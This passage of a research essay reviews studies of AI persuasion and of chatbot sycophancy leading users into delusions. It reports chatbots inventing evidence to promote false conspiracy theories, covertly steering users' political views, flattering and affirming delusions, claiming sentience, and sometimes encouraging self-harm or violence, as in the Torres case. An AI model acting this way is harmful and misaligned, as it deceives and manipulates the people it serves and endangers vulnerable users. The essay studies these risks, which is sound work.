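| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's 4.6 pp lead over the elite debaters comes from pooling all three experiments. The lead is 6.0 pp when the debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 4 pp behind the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

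Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. Those who returned could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1 pp, which could be chance.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. People gave about 7 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI. For this task the researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found that the conversations best at changing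 attitudes are not necessarily the best at getting people to act. A pound that someone has just received is easy to give away, so the result may not apply to larger sums.

Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect on this group had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Still, the remaining 1.9 pp effect makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

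### Volume, not mind-reading

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points (margin of error about ±1.7). Over a typical conversation, these limits cut the AI's output from about 1,900 words to 350, and its checkable claims from 37 to 12.

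This is hard to explain if AI is more persuasive because it understands people unusually well, since the slowed-down AI used the same models and could guess just as well from Anna's replies what she cares about. Participants' ratings also suggest that the advantage came from information. When the researchers imposed the limit, ratings for the strength of the arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 percentage points, while ratings for feeling understood fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

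However, the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Slow, short messages also give the reader more time to think of objections. *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments in which AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, partly addresses this problem. When the researchers told the AI to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with about 9 or 10 in other versions. But when they told it to be as brief as possible, which halved the words and removed about a third of the claims, they found no clear loss of persuasive effect.

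The two results may be compatible. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, persuasiveness rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. When the AI made 12 claims instead of 37, its persuasive effect was 4.2 percentage points smaller. On the same curve, removing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, too little for an experiment the size of *Just the Facts* to detect reliably.

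It is still unclear why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might persuade Anna a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument she finds convincing. She might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility comes close to manipulation, because it exploits a mental shortcut instead of giving her reasons.

Claims do not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, a summary of the experiment with 42,000 people, reports that the more information the chatbots put in their arguments, the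 less accurate they tended to be.

If AI persuades through volume, it should lose some of its advantage in speech, because nobody can take in 294 spoken words per second. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations still shifted opinions by up to about one point on a scale from −5 to 5, and opinions also shifted when the AI had no explicit instructions to persuade. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment in which an AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the effect depended on the topic and the person. Neither experiment shows whether AI would still beat a champion debater who could talk back.

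### Does it help to know the person?

The fear that campaigns will tailor messages to each voter's psychology goes back at least to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that built profiles of voters from Facebook data. In the experiment with 42,000 people, adapting arguments to someone's attitudes and background "did not do very much", as Simon puts it. Training models to persuade worked much better, making them up to 51% more persuasive, according to LSE.

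These experiments used fairly basic facts about people. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot used more intimate information, adapting to the heart rates and pupils of 24 participants. Before they knew about the sensing, they rated the persuasiveness of conversations with it at 3.75 on average, compared with 2.33 for conversations without it. After the researchers told them, the difference shrank to 0.33 and was no longer statistically reliable. But these ratings measured how persuasive the chatbot seemed, not whether participants changed their minds. With so few people, the result is more a reason to run a larger experiment than to worry.

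Ordinary chatbots already adapt to their users by remembering earlier conversations. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same political questions to their own accounts with memory on and with it off. The answers differed in structure, but only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate (Tameez, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). OpenAI was presumably trying to avoid endorsements, so the audit does not show what a company could do if it wanted to use those memories to persuade.

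Choosing whom to target may help a manipulator more than choosing what to say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that the most easily persuaded quarter of participants shifted more than twice as far as the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference. A manipulator could therefore gain by seeking out people who trust chatbots but seldom use them, even without tailoring the arguments.

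### Persuading people of things that are false

Costello and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The study had no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who discussed something else.

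The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, a difference small enough to be chance. The standard GPT-4o produced similar results and tried to promote the theory in 97% of cases, so its safeguards had little effect. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

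Debunking had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promoting a theory tended to convince many people that it might be true, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up.

Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from the approximately 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction.

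The model still persuaded some people, mostly by choosing true statements that gave a misleading picture. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little to correct. Instructing the model to be accurate therefore helps stop it from making things up, but does less to stop it from selecting facts that mislead. This safeguard also requires whoever writes the instructions to want accuracy, which a manipulator does not.

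Developers can build similar limits into the model itself. When the researchers tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Between 41 and 89% of the claims the other three made in favour of the theories were false, compared with under 4% for GPT-5.2. All four models came from large companies with safety teams, so the difference probably reflects training choices more than technical limits.

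Corrections worked very well. After the first experiment, the researchers told the people in the promotion group that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. This is encouraging, but the correction had three advantages that someone misled by a chatbot at home would normally lack: it came at once, addressed exactly the claims the person had heard, and included an admission of deceit.

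People were also reluctant to pass on what they had come to believe. Participants were asked to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. Their willingness to promote the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by only 4 to 9 points after conversations with the three models that agreed to promote the theory, and none of these increases was statistically reliable. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave this way online, a chatbot might convince Anna of a false belief more easily than the belief would spread from her to her neighbours.

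### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all these experiments, people sat down to a conversation about the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conversations that weren't set up to discuss it. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

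The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

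The gap most likely exists because the stealthy chatbot had few chances to persuade. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a letter rarely gives it a natural opening to discuss economic policy. Even with an opening, a reply that had to pass for ordinary help could hardly contain 37 claims. This fits the explanation based on volume, under which a few scattered remarks should persuade far less than 15 minutes of argument.

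Openness itself probably matters less. *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, so a manipulator may gain little by hiding the purpose. Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, whereas the effect of the stealthy chatbot's first-week arguments had almost two months to fade.

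The result might not hold for every topic. People regularly ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, so a chatbot with a hidden aim in one of these areas would have many more chances to pursue it. Stronger instructions could also make it raise the subject unprompted, although users might notice. Training it for persuasion would probably not be enough, since making it 51% more persuasive, the best result in the experiment with 42,000 people, would raise the stealth effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05.

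The effect could grow over a longer period, but even if it grew at the same rate for a year and none of it faded, it would reach 0.22 standard deviations, less than one open conversation produces. Changes in attitude do fade, so the real figure would presumably be lower. A few very long exchanges may work differently, as in delusional spirals, where a user grows more confident in a false belief that the chatbot keeps affirming. But users in these spirals keep returning to the subject, which Kalla's participants had no particular reason to do.

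An effect of 1 percentage point could still do harm, because a company whose chatbot had hundreds of millions of users could reach far more people than any canvassing firm. But with 3,160 people split into three groups, an effect this small is hard to measure precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be zero or a few times larger.

### From one conversation to a whole electorate

To estimate what a persuasive chatbot would do to a population, one has to multiply its effect by two other numbers:

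average lasting shift = effect × share who take part × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters about a policy, using an AI as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The effect on people who take part is 12.9 pp, and about 14% of it remains after several months. For the share who take part, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 midterms that used chatbots to text voters, of whom 1.7% replied. The result is:

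12.9 × 0.017 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03 pp

The campaign would have moved 1,700 people by just under 2 points each and had no effect on anyone else. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that everyone who replies has as full a conversation as a paid participant. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, also reports low participation, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to talk politics with an AI.

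A campaign that only needs the effect to last until election day can do better by waiting. If it sends its texts a month before the vote, about 40% of the effect might remain, or 0.09 pp. But participation matters most. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of American adults said they use AI to ask questions. If a company could get all of them to have a full persuasive conversation, the lasting shift would be about 0.8 pp, some 25 times the campaign's lasting shift. Kalla's experiment suggests that the company could not do this quietly.

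The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign saves by using AI. Simon quotes an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but smaller than the near-zero price of an AI conversation would suggest, because most of the money still goes on getting people to pay attention.

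### Is persuasion missing outside the laboratory?

Tadepalli argues that if the experiments are a good guide, the effects of AI persuasion should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. A late swing caused by the advertisements should have helped them, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have done no better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. He thinks the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

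He is probably right about attention, but the election results are weak evidence. If AI-written texts shift the average voter by a few hundredths of a point, no poll could detect it, even if the individual conversations worked. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Most of the money bought advertisements rather than conversations, so the election was hardly a test of what makes AI unusually persuasive. Networks of covert personas, such as those in the influence operations, also work differently because they make an opinion look popular.

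Campaigns have only just started using AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but let chatbots text voters for him. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so campaigns may well get better at using them. They might also put people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments force people to see the AI's messages and don't consider whether people see this kind of outreach as legitimate. Outside an experiment, voters who find it creepy can choose not to reply.

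However, people who do read the messages may not discount them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling the messages as AI-written did not change this effect, even though most participants believed the labels. Telling Anna that she is talking to a machine may therefore be fair to her but not protect her much.

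A better reply to Tadepalli is that AI does not have to win people's attention if they come to it with questions. Werdmuller quotes tests in which *The Washington Post* asked chatbots about the election. ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man had built the site with AI to influence such answers. The tests measured only citations, so they do not show that he changed anyone's mind. But he had avoided the problem of the 1.7% reply rate, because everyone who saw his material had asked for an answer.

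Tadepalli also leaves out AI systems that control a platform and could choose what people see. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an extreme version, in which a future AI targets a person, her allies and nearly all the information that reaches her. Attention would then no longer be scarce, and no independent person would be left to correct a false claim. Today's experiments provide little evidence about such a case because they measure what one chatbot can do when it doesn't control Anna's neighbours, her newspapers or what she sees through her window.

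## How long chatbot conversations can lead to delusions

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant with no history of mental illness, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* reports that in 2025 he began asking it about the theory that we live in a simulation. Within weeks he believed that his universe was false and that he could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks that most everyday beliefs would be true even in a lifelong simulation.

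eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* describes some of what the chatbot wrote. It told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake them from within. It suggested that he leave his friends and family and change his medication, and it described the drug ketamine as a "temporary pattern liberator". Torres took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. When he asked whether he could fly if he thought hard enough, it said yes.

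He survived. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases, and that serious ones have been linked to at least 14 deaths. In these cases, which the paper calls delusional spirals, the chatbot keeps affirming a growing false belief.

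In most persuasion experiments, a researcher told the chatbot what to argue, but as far as anyone knows, nobody told ChatGPT to convince Torres of anything. When he eventually accused it of deceiving him, it replied that it had lied, manipulated him and done the same to 12 other people. This reply is poor evidence of a plan, because a chatbot that agrees with a user's theory of the universe may also agree with his accusations.

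### How training produces agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user, whether or not the user is right. It seems to come largely from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not they are accurate.

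Training a chatbot on human ratings can teach it to flatter users even if nobody intends that. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that the council is covering up a series of arson attacks. One draft reply praises her instincts, and another points out that the fire brigade blamed faulty wiring. If raters prefer the first kind of reply even slightly more often, training will push the model towards it.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all show the tendency, so it is unlikely to be one company's mistake. Correcting it can also be unpopular. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5, many users complained that it was cold, and the company made it friendlier again within weeks (Nielsen and Osler, *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, 2026).

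Social media can also show people what they already believe, but Au Yeung and colleagues think chatbots differ because the user's messages shape the replies, which in turn shape what the user believes and writes next. Chatbots also seem more human than a social media feed. In one experiment the researchers cite, users trusted a system more when it had a voice and called itself "I".

### A rational user and a flattering bot

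It is tempting to think that only careless or gullible people could spiral. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what she reads, apart from not knowing that the bot flatters her. In their model the user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question. Suppose that Anna starts out 50% sure of the cover-up, and that there isn't one. Each round of conversation has four steps:

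1. Anna states a view. The more she believes in the cover-up, the more often she says so. If she is 60% sure, she voices the suspicion 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately samples two relevant facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards a cover-up. If there really were a cover-up, these chances would be the other way round.
3. The bot picks something to report. In an impartial reply, it chooses one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the view Anna has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
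4. Anna updates her belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Each message has a 3/5 chance of supporting the cover-up theory if it is true and a 2/5 chance if it is false, so a supporting message multiplies her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. If she starts from even odds, one supporting message takes her to 60%, two to 69% and three to 77%, and it takes twelve to pass 99%. An opposing message divides her odds by 1.5, which cancels one supporting message, so to pass 99% she needs at least 12 more supporting messages than opposing ones.

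Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a user becoming at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies. With an impartial bot, spirals were very rare, because the chance of ever getting 12 more misleading messages than accurate ones is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The replies carried no information about the world, so users tended to become convinced of whichever view they happened to state first. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial bot.

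The danger comes from a feedback loop, which follows from the model's rules. If s is the share of sycophantic replies and b is Anna's belief in the cover-up, then:

chance that the next message supports the cover-up = s × b + (1 − s) × 2/5

When half the replies are sycophantic, this chance rises above 50% once Anna is more than 60% sure. From then on, the conversation tends to move her further from the truth. A rough calculation from these rules gives about a 30% chance that she ends up 99% sure. The bot is not trying to convince her of a cover-up. If she had started out doubting it, the same loop would probably have moved her towards the truth.

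To separate the effect of flattery from that of inaccuracy, the researchers also simulated a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's view. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every level.

Based on a test called SycEval, Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that real chatbots are 50 to 70% sycophantic. That is probably too high for this purpose. Au Yeung and colleagues report that, in the same test, models abandoned a correct answer to match a user's mistaken belief in only 14.66% of cases. At 15%, the calculated risk is at most about 6%, and the average message leans towards the truth however confident Anna has become. But SycEval used mathematics and medical questions, which have correct answers that a model may have learned. A model may agree with a false belief more readily when someone asks about the hidden nature of reality.

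### Truthful bots and forewarned users

In a second set of simulations, the bot could report only true facts but could still choose which of its two facts to mention. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy. If Anna voices her suspicion, the bot has a true fact that supports it unless both facts point the other way, which happens 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, of the time. It can therefore encourage her in 64% of rounds, although only 40% of all facts support her suspicion.

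A real chatbot has far more than two facts to choose from. With ten, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one supported her. Costello and colleagues' instruction to be accurate also left the chatbot free to choose which facts to present.

Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew how a sycophantic bot chose its replies but had to work out from the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. These users spiralled much less often. When the bot invented claims, their risk was significantly higher than with an impartial bot only if 10 to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above that, users noticed the constant agreement and stopped trusting the bot. A sycophantic bot that stated only facts misled warned users more often than one that invented claims, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it relies on selected facts.

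For these ideal users, probability theory limits the remaining risk to about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even such a small risk matters when chatbots have so many users. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

Real users may benefit less from a warning. Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, both began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions kept growing. Other studies have found that some people who notice the flattery become more sceptical, while others welcome it. One user said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

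### What the model leaves out

The model explains how a suspicion grows better than it explains where the suspicion comes from. Few people start out 50% sure that they live in a false universe. If Anna began at 1 in 1,000, she would need 29 more supporting messages than opposing ones to reach 99%. She would also state the false view so rarely that a sycophantic bot would mostly confirm the truth. Something else would therefore have to bring her to serious doubt first, such as a crisis, an illness, a friend or an evening of reading about simulation theory.

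Anna also hears only from the chatbot. A sister who laughed at the theory would count as evidence against it, so someone who cuts ties with family, as Torres did, loses a correction that the model never includes. But the model's users treat every message as new evidence, whereas a careful person might notice that the chatbot was repeating the same point. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only beliefs. A single probability cannot represent the excessive time people in these episodes often spend with the chatbot or their withdrawal from others.

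### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about real spirals. The researchers collected the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, some through a survey and some through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 message features, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to detect them. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human readers 77.9% of the time.

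The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and falsely implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of AI sentience. Some users developed rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next.

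In one place the paper reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, and in another, more than 70%. Both figures need some care, because one of the six behaviours counted as sycophantic was summarising what the user had said to show understanding, which good listeners also do and which appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often the same behaviours occur in conversations that do no harm.

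In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to send them.

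The chatbots were least reliable when users were in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but in 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated it. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's summary, but in 17% according to another passage.

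### Tests of newer models

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, so developers could reasonably reply that the problem is limited to an old model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (April 2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. They used another AI to play a troubled user in 14 scenarios, including vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. They ran each scenario for 20 turns with both models, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API, the connection that programmers use, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

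On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and later said the result read like a real leak. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and flattered the user more often than it disagreed. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern seems much safer for a user who is spiralling into delusion.

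The same model could behave very differently depending on whether the researchers used the API or the website. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour as on the website and suggested help only a fortieth as often. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Many safety tests use only the API, so their results may not describe what people like Torres encounter.

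*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on real conversations instead of invented ones. It used 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 affected users. At each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the conversation so far and asked it for the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, grouped into categories. For three of these categories, the table gives the percentage of checks that found the behaviour.

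| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Relationship-building | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2 | 67.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6 | 11.1 | under 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 | – | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 |

GPT-5.4's results are best compared with those of the retested GPT-4o, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and almost any second attempt would look better. Even so, the fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is large and suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem. Newer or larger models were not always safer, though. Claude Opus 4.7 engaged in relationship-building in 27.0% of checks, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Moore and colleagues advise against ranking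 companies by these results because the companies' models came out at different times.

Some chatbot behaviours got worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Short tests can therefore miss the conditions in which delusions develop. Models may fail partly because they treat the conversation as fiction, which the user may not realise. A Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love made it "alive".

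Neither test measured changes in anyone's beliefs. In *DelusionEval*, the models continued conversations that contained another chatbot's earlier replies, and their own replies might have kept the conversations from reaching that point. On the other hand, neither study tested ChatGPT's ability to remember earlier conversations. All the models in both studies now have successors, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how safe today's models are.

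### How many people are affected

Chat logs from people who report harm cannot show how common it is. The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes its estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI called the figures rough and said that the categories overlap.

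OpenAI also estimated that its updated model fell short of the company's own standards for such conversations 65 to 80% less often. Both *DelusionEval* and Kirgis and colleagues also found improvements between OpenAI's models, but outsiders have not verified the company's figures.

Anthropic's study of conversations with its model Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), came closer to measuring changed beliefs. It looked for "disempowerment", which includes distortion of a user's view of reality, and found severe potential for such distortion in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, it found evidence that distortion had actually occurred. Software development made up around 40% of use but carried very little risk, so these averages understate the risk in personal conversations. At the 0.048% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with signs of actual distortion.

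OpenAI counted people over a week, while Anthropic counted conversations, so their similar percentages aren't directly comparable. Someone who talks to a chatbot 50 times a week has many more chances to be counted in OpenAI's figure than a single conversation has to be counted in Anthropic's.

Neither figure shows that chatbots make people ill. Among any 800 million people, hundreds of thousands would have symptoms of psychosis or mania in a given week even if chatbots did not exist. OpenAI's count includes such people if they mention their symptoms to ChatGPT, along with anyone whose symptoms the chatbot made worse. Similarly, when Claude supports a false belief in Anthropic's study, the conversation does not show how firmly the user already held it, or whether a friend or a website would have supported it instead.

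To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not have those conversations. They could follow heavy and light users over time, but people who are becoming unwell may talk to chatbots more, which would make it look as if the chatbots had caused the illness. A stronger test would randomly assign users to a more or less sycophantic version of the same model and compare their beliefs months later. Kalla's eight-week experiment on political persuasion shows that such a design is practical. A company could hardly justify making its chatbot more sycophantic for people at risk, but it could make it less sycophantic for a random half of users.

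### Cause, trigger or subject matter

Clinicians disagree about how much chatbots contribute to psychosis. The strongest view is that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. A more cautious view is that it triggers an episode in someone already vulnerable, or worsens one that has already begun. Or the chatbot may only supply the subject of a delusion that would otherwise have been about something else.

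In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a case whose possible causes are hard to separate. Ms. A came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. In hospital, her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later the psychosis returned. Any one of these changes, or all of them together, might have brought it back. Torres's case is similarly hard to interpret, because ketamine can itself disturb a person's sense of reality.

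Nielsen and Osler doubt that chatbots cause psychosis on their own, arguing that with so many users, we might expect significantly more clinical cases if they did. This argument is reasonable against a common effect but weak against a rare one. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, that would be 8,000 cases a year among 800 million users, but they would be spread across the world among far more cases with other causes, and nobody has counted carefully enough to notice them. A search of psychiatrists' notes did find 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but such notes depend on whether the psychiatrist asked about chatbot use.

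The claim that a chatbot merely colours a delusion also seems too weak for some of these cases. In 1810 a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler cite him to show that delusions about technology are old. But the air loom did not exist, whereas ChatGPT did tell Torres that he was a Breaker. Au Yeung and colleagues regard this as new, because the chatbot helps build the delusion and adds details the user had not thought of. The chat logs support this, but the logs cannot show that the users would otherwise have stayed well. The middle view, that chatbots worsen or trigger episodes in vulnerable people, currently fits the evidence best.

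### Is "AI psychosis" a sound category?

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis. Most reported cases involve delusions, usually grandiose ones, while hallucinations are rare and classic disordered speech is not prominent. Some researchers therefore prefer "AI-associated delusions". Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" to avoid claiming a cause, and think recognising it might help clinicians to notice cases, researchers to agree on what to count and regulators to track harm. They also give reasons to wait before recognising it. Existing diagnoses may cover many cases, dramatic stories are more likely to reach journalists, and a psychosis label may draw attention away from mania, eating disorders or emotional dependence.

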